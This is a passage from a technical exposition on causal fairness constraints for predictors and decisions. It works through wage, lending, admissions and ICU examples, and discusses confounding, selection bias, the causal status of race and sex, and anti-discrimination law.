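With the original shares, the average prediction under f0 is 5.87 dollars higher for people with A = 1 than for people with A = 0. Under f* the gap is still 3.30 dollars, even though the ATE is zero. The gap remains because 71% of people with A = 1 come from the north, where wages are higher, compared with only 38% of people with A = 0.

Causal fairness researchers call an association between A and the prediction that is not an effect of A a "spurious effect". Plecko and Bareinboim measure it by setting A to 1 for everyone and comparing the people who really have A = 1 with those who really have A = 0. Under f*, the average predictions for these groups are 18.04 and 14.83 dollars, so the spurious effect accounts for 3.22 dollars of the gap. The other 0.08 dollars is an effect of A among people with A = 0. It remains because the limit applies to the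 average effect over the whole population, and the people with A = 0 come disproportionately from the south, where the effect is positive.

Whether the remaining gap is a failure depends on the purpose of the limit. If the limit is meant to stop A from influencing predictions, the gap is correct, because A does not cause people to come from the north. Closing the gap would require ignoring region or treating people from the same region differently according to A.

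Others object that the link between A and W may result from injustice, as when historical segregation ties birthplace to race. Plecko and Bareinboim's "causal statistical parity" therefore requires the direct, indirect and spurious effects all to be zero. A predictor can be unaffected by A along every causal path and still fail this test. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* proves that zero slopes along all such paths remove the direct and indirect effects, but its result does not cover the spurious one.

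The table shows what closing the gap in the regional example would require. Each row describes the lowest-risk predictor that meets the stated requirement.

| Requirement | ATE | Gap between groups | Effect in north | Effect in south | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (f0) | 3.00 | 5.87 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Zero ATE (f*) | 0 | 3.30 | −0.34 | 0.34 | 1.76 |
| Zero effect in each region | 0 | 3.36 | 0 | 0 | 1.78 |
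| Zero gap | −2.87 | 0 | −3.87 | −1.87 | 7.83 |
| Zero ATE and zero gap | 0 | 0 | −5.42 | 5.42 | 19.11 |

Requiring a zero gap alone creates an effect against people with A = 1 that is almost as large as the original effect in their favour. Requiring a zero ATE as well produces opposite effects of 5.42 dollars in the two regions, which are larger than any effect in f0. The only predictor with no gap and no effect in either region predicts the same wage for everyone and has an excess risk of 27.79.

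### From scores to decisions

Limiting the ATE of a score does not limit the ATE of decisions based on that score. Suppose a lender uses f* and accepts applicants whose predicted wage is at least 21 dollars. The lender accepts northerners with A = 0, whose predicted wage is 21.17 dollars, and rejects northerners with A = 1, whose predicted wage is 20.83 dollars, along with everyone from the south. The lender would accept half of all applicants if everyone had A = 0 and none if everyone had A = 1. The decision therefore has an ATE of −50 percentage points, even though the score has an ATE of zero.

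With a cut-off of 11 dollars, the lender accepts all northerners and, in the south, only people with A = 1. The ATE on the decision is now +50 points. Under f0, it would be +50 points at either cut-off, so the limit leaves the effect on decisions unchanged at 11 dollars and reverses it at the other cut-off.

The effects are this extreme because the example has only four different predictions. When scores are spread out, switching A changes the decision only for people whose two predictions fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. The average effect on the score still does not determine how many such people there are, or whether they gain or lose.

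If the predictor uses only A and W, leaving A out fixes this for every cut-off. The analyst can also limit the effect on the decision itself. Let d(Z) be the probability of accepting someone with inputs Z, and suppose the lender gains f0 − c from each acceptance. The lender then wants to maximize E[d(f0 − c)] subject to E[kd] = 0. With a multiplier λ, the objective becomes E[d(f0 − c − λk)], so the best rule is to accept people for whom

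f0 − λk > c,

and to choose at random in the case of a tie if necessary. The left side has the same form as the constrained predictor under squared error, but λ now has to bring the effect on decisions to zero, and its value changes with c.

### The Pareto-dominance argument

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue more generally that causal limits on decisions almost always lead to policies that everyone with a stake in the outcome would want to replace.

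The main example is a college that can admit half of its applicants and sees each applicant's race and test score. Some decision-makers care only about how many of the admitted students will graduate, while others also value admitting more students from a disadvantaged group, to varying degrees. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another policy within the admissions limit that all of these decision-makers prefer.

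All these decision-makers rank applicants within a group by their chance of graduating. An undominated policy must therefore admit the top applicants from each group, although the cut-off may differ between groups. Any other policy rejects someone while admitting a weaker applicant from the same group, and swapping the two would produce more graduates without changing the balance between groups.

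With two groups, the college chooses only two cut-offs, and once it sets one, the number of places to fill determines the other. This single free choice is normally not enough to satisfy a fairness definition that imposes many separate equations. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every population, every policy that meets such a definition is strongly Pareto dominated. "Almost every" has a technical meaning here, which is that the exceptions are so rare that a small change to the population would eliminate them.

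For path-specific fairness, the definition closest to the limits discussed here, the theorem has the following conditions:

- The decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all, and on the ranking within each group.
- The value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, so that no large set of applicants is tied. The same must hold for the values applicants would have had under a different A.
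- The definition requires a zero effect separately within each of a finite number of strata, and at least two of these strata contain members of every group.

The requirement is most restrictive when the strata are as fine as the data allow. In the college example, the college must then admit everyone with the same probability. The applicants with the highest chance of admission must have a chance equal to the average they would have had as members of the other group, where they could have had any test score. An average equals the maximum only if every value does, so everyone in the other group must also have this highest chance. Applying the requirement to that group then gives all applicants the same chance. If the college also recorded age, and age were unrelated to race, it could admit students by age alone. The result depends on race affecting scores unpredictably. If race shifted every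 score by the same constant, the college could use two cut-offs that differ by that constant.

### Does the argument apply to limits on averages?

Nilforoshan and colleagues remark that policies are "typically still" dominated under variants that do not use the finest strata, such as Nabi and Shpitser's. But their theorem requires at least two strata, so it does not establish this for a limit on a single average. The counting argument doesn't establish it either, because a zero ATE and the budget impose only two equations on the college's two cut-offs.

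Their own admissions example contains a counterexample. Nothing in it confounds race with the other variables, so the total effect of race on admission is the difference between the two groups' admission rates. A college that admits the top half of each group meets the limit exactly. The disadvantaged group has lower scores on average, so this policy sets a lower cut-off for it. For a decision-maker who places a certain value on diversity, this policy is the best possible one, so no other policy can dominate it.

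An undominated policy can also have zero direct effect in this example. Zero direct effect requires the same test-score cut-off for both groups. Among applicants with the same score, those from the disadvantaged group are somewhat less well prepared on average, so someone with a moderate preference for diversity would again choose a common cut-off.

This may not hold if the test understates the disadvantaged group's preparation. A common cut-off would then reject some members of that group who were more likely to graduate than the weakest admitted students from the other group. Lowering the cut-off for the disadvantaged group and raising it for the other would increase both diversity and the number of graduates, so the common cut-off would be dominated.

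The argument is stronger against decisions that use f* as a score. The correction is proportional to k, which usually varies within a group, so it can change the ranking within that group. For example, suppose two applicants with A = 1 have graduation probabilities of 0.62 and 0.60 and weights of 5 and 2. If f* subtracts 0.02 times the weight, their scores become 0.52 and 0.56. A college with a cut-off between these scores admits the applicant who is less likely to graduate, and every decision-maker in the example would prefer to admit the other applicant instead. The cut-off rule f0 − λk > c has the same flaw. A policy that meets the limit by changing only the two group cut-offs avoids this flaw, but the result is generally somewhat worse for a lender or college that cares only about f0.

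Requiring a zero effect in each region prevents cancellation but makes this problem worse. With two regions, the two zero-effect requirements and the budget give three equations, which two cut-offs usually cannot satisfy. An analyst who wants to protect people in every region must therefore normally accept a policy that is dominated in this sense.

How much that matters depends on whether only outcomes count. Nilforoshan and colleagues propose including the value of diversity in the objective and choosing the best policy without a fairness limit. They acknowledge that this requires estimating the effects of decisions and getting people to state their preferences. Their approach also permits different cut-offs for different races whenever these improve the outcome. The theorem assumes that decision-makers judge a policy only by who gets admitted, so it leaves out the preference of someone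 who thinks it wrong in itself for race to affect a decision. That person could reasonably prefer the dominated policy, even knowing it leads to fewer graduates and less diversity.

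## When the causal assumptions are wrong or disputed

Analysts use the same causal assumptions to train a predictor and to check that it satisfies a causal limit, so if an assumption is false, the predictor can violate the limit and still pass the check. How much harm this does depends on whether the user only wants to limit the effect of the protected attribute A on the predictions or also wants to draw conclusions about A's effect on the outcome.

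### Unmeasured confounding

A hidden common cause of the mediators and the outcome can completely mask a direct effect on the outcome. In a made-up example with the same shares as the first wage example, half the population are men, and 20% of women and 60% of men have a degree. Half of each sex is talented, but the data do not record talent. Talent adds 6 dollars to the hourly wage, and employers pay men 1 dollar more than women with the same education and talent. Among the talented, 40% of women and 80% of men get a degree. Among everyone else, no women and 40% of men do.

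All women with a degree are therefore talented, compared with two thirds of men with one. Among people without a degree, 37.5% of women and 25% of men are talented. An analyst who compares men and women with the same education finds that men earn 0.25 dollars more than women without a degree and 1.00 dollar less with one. Weighting these two gaps by women's education gives an estimated direct effect of 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 1.00 = 0, while the true effect is 1 dollar.

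The analyst would leave f0 unchanged because it already meets a zero limit. This is correct for the predictions, since the average direct effect of sex on f0 is zero. But anyone who used the same estimate to audit the employers would wrongly clear them.

Hidden confounding between A and the mediators is worse, because it also makes the predictions violate the limit. Suppose A is an ethnic group instead of sex, with the same degree rates and the same f* as in the first wage example. The data do not record family wealth. Three quarters of people with A = 1 come from wealthy families, compared with a quarter of people with A = 0. If everyone had A = 0, 50% of people from wealthy families and 10% of others would get a degree.

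Among people who actually have A = 0, this gives a degree rate of 20%, which the analyst uses for γ̂. If everyone had A = 0, half of them would come from wealthy families and the rate would be 30%. Compared with A = 0, f* predicts 0.25 dollars less for people with A = 1 who have no degree and 1.00 dollar more for those who have one. The estimated NDE is therefore 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0. The true NDE is 0.7 × (−0.25) + 0.3 × 1.00 = 0.125 dollars, and a larger sample would not reduce the error.

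An ATE limit on the predictions does not have this weakness, because it does not involve the mediators.

### Sensitivity analysis

The data cannot show how strong hidden confounding is. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst assumes a certain strength, calculates how wrong the result could then be, and repeats this for other strengths. Someone who knows the subject has to judge which strengths are plausible.

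Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, developed such an analysis for counterfactual fairness, the stricter criterion that applies to each individual. One of their examples predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores, with race as the protected attribute. In the assumed graph, race affects both inputs, and earlier grades affect the test score. Each input also has an error term, which stands for everything the graph leaves out. The procedure has four steps:

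1. Fit the graph as if the two errors were independent, and train a predictor that uses only the estimated errors.
2. Fit the graph again with a chosen correlation between the errors, which represents hidden confounding.
3. Use this second fit to compute the grades and test score each student would have had with a different race.
4. Feed these values through the first fit and measure how much the prediction changes.

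The average squared change measures unfairness. With two inputs, the analyst repeats the procedure over a grid of correlations. With more inputs, the analyst uses a gradient-based search to look for the correlations, up to a chosen size, that make unfairness greatest.

In the law school data, unfairness rose quickly at small positive correlations, grew slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the first rise and numerical instability caused the last. They found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, where they predicted health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation. At every correlation they tried, the predictor scored as less unfair than both a predictor trained on all the features and one trained on all except race.

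This comparison is weaker than it looks because the score for the two baselines is the average squared distance between their predictions and those of the counterfactually fair predictor. This score does not measure how the baselines respond to a change of race, and it does not depend on the hidden confounding.

The experiments also test correlation between the errors in earlier grades and the test score, a kind of confounding that should do little harm. With correlated errors, the regression for the test score absorbs the part of its error that the error in earlier grades predicts, so the estimated error is a mixture of the two true errors. Neither true error changes when race changes, so the prediction doesn't change either, however strong the correlation. Much of the measured unfairness therefore probably comes from how the models were fitted, for example from regularization. Confounding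 would matter more if the errors were correlated with race itself, or if the graph had no arrow from race to the test score.

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, allow for hidden confounding with the protected attribute. They derive upper and lower bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects, then train a neural network to keep the worst case within a chosen limit. For a binary attribute A, their parameter Γ caps how much knowledge of the hidden confounder could change the odds that A = 1, and Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. Training the predictor requires Γ only for the mediators, because the predictor's output replaces the outcome.

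In the ethnic group example, people from wealthy families have odds of 3 to 1 of belonging to the group with A = 1, compared with even odds overall, so Γ is 3. An analyst who allows for this much confounding can say only that between 13% and 40% of people would have a degree under A = 0. The NDE of f* is then between −0.08 and 0.25 dollars, a range that includes the true value of 0.125.

Schröder and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data with hidden confounding of the direct path. The table shows the bounds on the direct effect, averaged over five runs.

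| Training | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness limit | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Limit that assumes no hidden confounding | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Limit on the worst case | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The result in the last row is partly due to the design, since training minimized the same bounds reported in the test. Its advantage over the middle row is uncertain because the middle row varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A separate check provides better evidence, since the bounds contained the true effect whenever Γ was large enough.

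They also predicted sentence lengths for drug offenders from a US survey of prison inmates. The network trained without limits predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the robust one predicted similar lengths for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in these data, so the result cannot show whether the bounds were right.

For the NDE to be zero regardless of hidden confounding, the two groups must get the same prediction at every value of the mediators. Leaving A out of the predictor achieves this without estimating the mediator distribution. In the first wage example, this removes the assumption and raises the excess risk only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.83.

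### Errors in the graph

Before computing weights, the analyst has to sort the inputs into covariates and mediators. In Nabi and Benkeser's method, a variable is a covariate if it lies on no causal path from the protected attribute A to the outcome Y, so a mistake in the causal graph changes which effect the limit applies to.

Suppose an analyst wants to remove the total effect of sex in the first wage example but lists education as a covariate. The ATE formula then compares men and women with the same education and averages over the education levels of the whole population, which gives a direct effect of sex instead of the total effect.

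| Group | f0 | f* with education as a covariate |
|---|---|---|
| Women, no degree | 10 | 10.62 |
| Women, degree | 14 | 15.66 |
| Men, no degree | 12 | 10.76 |
| Men, degree | 16 | 15.45 |

The analyst would report an ATE of zero. The actual total effect of sex on these predictions is 1.94 dollars, down from 3.60.

The opposite mistake makes the predictor less accurate. If the analyst in the regional wage example treats region as a mediator, a predictor under the ATE limit can no longer use it. With no other covariates, the predictor has to predict the same wage for everyone, and the excess risk rises from 1.76 to 27.79.

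The data alone cannot settle whether an arrow runs from A to a variable or the other way, because both directions can produce exactly the same records. Even specialists are often unsure which to choose. Schröder and colleagues call criminal history an observed confounder when they introduce their prison example, but use the prisoner's history as a mediator in the experiment.

### Selection into the data

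A data set may contain only people who got through an earlier selection, which A may have influenced. Such selection may have produced a misleading direct effect in intensive care data. In *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025) studied hospital deaths among 1,035,890 intensive care patients in Australia, 38,736 of them Indigenous, and 38,844 patients at a hospital in Boston, 4,640 of them African-American. They split the difference in death rates between the majority and minority groups into three parts, with positive numbers meaning a higher death rate for the majority group.

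| Percentage points | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded (age, sex and, in Australia, socioeconomic status) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Indirect (chronic health, diagnosis, severity) | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Total difference | −0.4 | 0.8 |

The direct effect favours minority patients in both countries. Plečko and colleagues suggest that this apparent protection comes from who gets admitted to intensive care. People with poor access to primary care may end up there with conditions that a family doctor could have treated earlier. Minority patients would then be less ill, on average, than majority patients with the same recorded severity.

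Suppose, for example, that half of all people with a given recorded severity have a 20% risk of death and the other half have a 5% risk, regardless of group. Everyone at high risk enters intensive care, as do 20% of low-risk people in the majority and 60% of low-risk people in the minority. The death rate in intensive care is then 17.5% for the majority and 14.4% for the minority, even though group membership doesn't affect anyone's risk.

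Several findings fit this explanation. Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason, but 14% less likely to enter it for planned surgery. The protective effect appeared mainly among medical admissions. Minority patients were also more likely to return to intensive care. A biological cause seems unlikely, because the same pattern appeared in two populations with very different ancestry and did not appear among surgical patients.

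Even so, the evidence is indirect. Across 12 combinations of age and admission type, the correlation between extra admissions and the protective effect was only 0.45, and Plečko and colleagues acknowledge that other factors, such as how common each disease is, could contribute. The review *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu, 2025) attributes the effect to selection more firmly than the original study does.

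A zero limit on the NDE would raise the predicted risk of death for minority patients and lower it for the majority. If selection explains the direct effect, f0's predictions were right for the patients in intensive care, and the limit would make minority patients look sicker than they are.

The study also shows how hard it can be to classify variables as confounders or mediators. It treats age as a confounder, but Indigenous patients were on average 13.6 years younger than other patients. Plečko and colleagues attribute this gap largely to chronic illness and poor access to primary care. If these result from belonging to a minority, age at admission is partly a mediator, and some of the effect that the study labels confounded is indirect.

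In some data sets, the way people were selected demonstrably rules out the usual causal models. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* gives a test for this, based on the idea that sex at birth is close to random in the general population. Models with independent errors give the right counterfactuals in the selected data only if selection preserves this randomness. This requires a woman's chance of entering the data to be a fixed multiple of the chance she would have had as a man.

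In the Adult data, this multiple is 0.475 because the data contain about twice as many men as women, so no woman's chance of being included could exceed 47.5%. But the data set includes everyone in the census records who meets certain conditions, such as positive working hours, so women who meet them have a 100% chance. Passing the test would not show that the models are right. The test does not cover race, because a child's race is associated from birth with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood.

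Selection matters most for the NDE limit, because the mediators of selected people with A = 0 may differ from those other selected people would have had under A = 0. An ATE limit on the predictions still holds for people who enter the data in the same way.

### Can race or sex be a cause?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject the way causal graphs represent social groups. A causal graph requires modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could change while the others stay the same. They argue that sex, as a social category, does not meet this requirement because it partly consists of what the graph shows as its effects.

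They use religion as an analogy. A graph might have arrows from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible, but these practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is. If the arrows were modular, all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a Jewish temple without changing what being Catholic means or any of its other effects.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply their argument to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants, but women applied more often to competitive departments, and the gap vanished within departments. Pearl's graph separates a direct effect of sex on admission from an indirect effect through the choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association of mathematics with men is part of the social meaning of sex, so an analysis that separates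 the two no longer measures the effect of sex. They propose first modeling what makes up the category, then debating which ways of treating its members are fair.

The objection challenges the claim that a predictor does not discriminate if θ(f) = 0. It also casts doubt on the NDE's reference point, the education a man would have had as a woman. Analysts can still calculate θ(f). Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can change a single feature for an individual, for example by telling a decision-maker about a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility. An analyst can likewise change A in a predictor's input and compare the results.

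One response, from Greiner and Rubin (2011) in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, is to replace a person's actual race or sex with the race or sex a decision-maker perceives, which an experiment can vary. In the blog post *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner suggests that the treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait, so whatever happened earlier is a covariate. For a judge who first sees a defendant at a bail hearing, prior convictions would be covariates instead of mediators, so a predictor under the ATE limit could use them. A user who thinks that convictions reflect biased policing would not accept this.

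*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* argues that perceptions of a person's race are also hard to separate from perceptions of their other relevant features, because each often helps determine the other.

Another response is to accept causes that nobody can manipulate. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, defends this view with structural causal models, in which an equation can describe how an outcome depends on a variable even if no experiment could set it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the difficulty is not a lack of tools, because a social category stripped of its defining features would be something else. They compare this to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves a hydroxide ion with different properties.

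Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, try to keep both the social account of race and the causal account of discrimination. They treat race as a high-level description of lower-level features, much as "red" is a high-level description of a crimson object. If a bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson object, it is true both that it pecked because the object was crimson and that it pecked because the object was red. On this model, a change of race is a change in some of the lower-level features, so we should not expect to vary race while holding all of them fixed.

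This makes the causal claim coherent, but someone still has to decide which features make up race and which are only its effects. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that different choices can lead to different conclusions about whether discrimination occurred.

*Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) gives an example from an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates. The voters showed no detectable preference when the candidates' other traits were held equal, but a clear one when those traits differed as they typically do between ethnic groups. The same randomized experiment supports both estimates, so statistics alone cannot determine which one to use.

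The distinction also applies to predictors. The ATE limit compares the groups under the same covariate distribution. If each group instead keeps its actual covariate distribution, the effect becomes the gap in average predictions between the groups. Someone who sees regional background as part of what the group is would therefore count the gap that f* leaves in the regional wage example as an effect of A.

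### Using the attribute at prediction time

Computing f* for a new person requires knowing that person's A, and two people who differ only in A can get different predictions. Using A this way may be unlawful in some settings, even when the purpose is to remove an effect of A.

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, for example, bars employers from taking certain actions because of a person's sex, race or other protected traits. In a 2020 ruling that Mossé and colleagues quote, the Supreme Court described the law's test as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An employer who hires by a cut-off on f* could fail this test because, as in the earlier lending example, changing A alone can change the decision even when the score has an ATE of zero.

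Title VII also applies when a protected trait was only "a motivating factor" among others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite this wording against Pearl's suggestion that the direct effect captures what the law prohibits. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also barred employers from adjusting employment test scores on the basis of race or sex, which is very close to what f* does. Other rules govern lending, insurance and the courts, so a user has to check which law applies in each case.

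Schröder and colleagues note that privacy laws can prevent analysts from collecting A. Without any records of A, nobody can estimate the weights for f* or check an ATE or NDE limit.

The three simple predictors described earlier meet the NDE limit and do not need a new person's A. Only two of them, averaging over A and setting it to a reference value, need A in training.

If the limit forbids paths through mediators that the predictor uses, ignoring A is not enough. The formula for f* can be adapted to this case. Let X be all the inputs except A, let g0(X) = E[Y | X] be the best predictor without A, and let k̄(X) = E[k | X] be the average weight among people with the same X. For any predictor that uses only X, the constraint value is E[k̄f], so under squared error the best one that meets the limit is

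g* = g0 − E[k̄ g0] k̄ / E[k̄²].

For the NDE, k̄ is zero everywhere, so g0 already meets the limit and needs no correction.

Suppose a user wants to remove the total effect of sex in the first wage example but still use education. If the predictor may use sex, the best one predicts 1.60 dollars less for men than for women with the same education, to offset men's higher degree rate, and has an excess risk of 3.24. With a single yes-or-no mediator, a predictor that may not use sex can remove the total effect only by ignoring education too. The formula then gives a prediction of 12.60 dollars for everyone, and the excess risk is 6.44.
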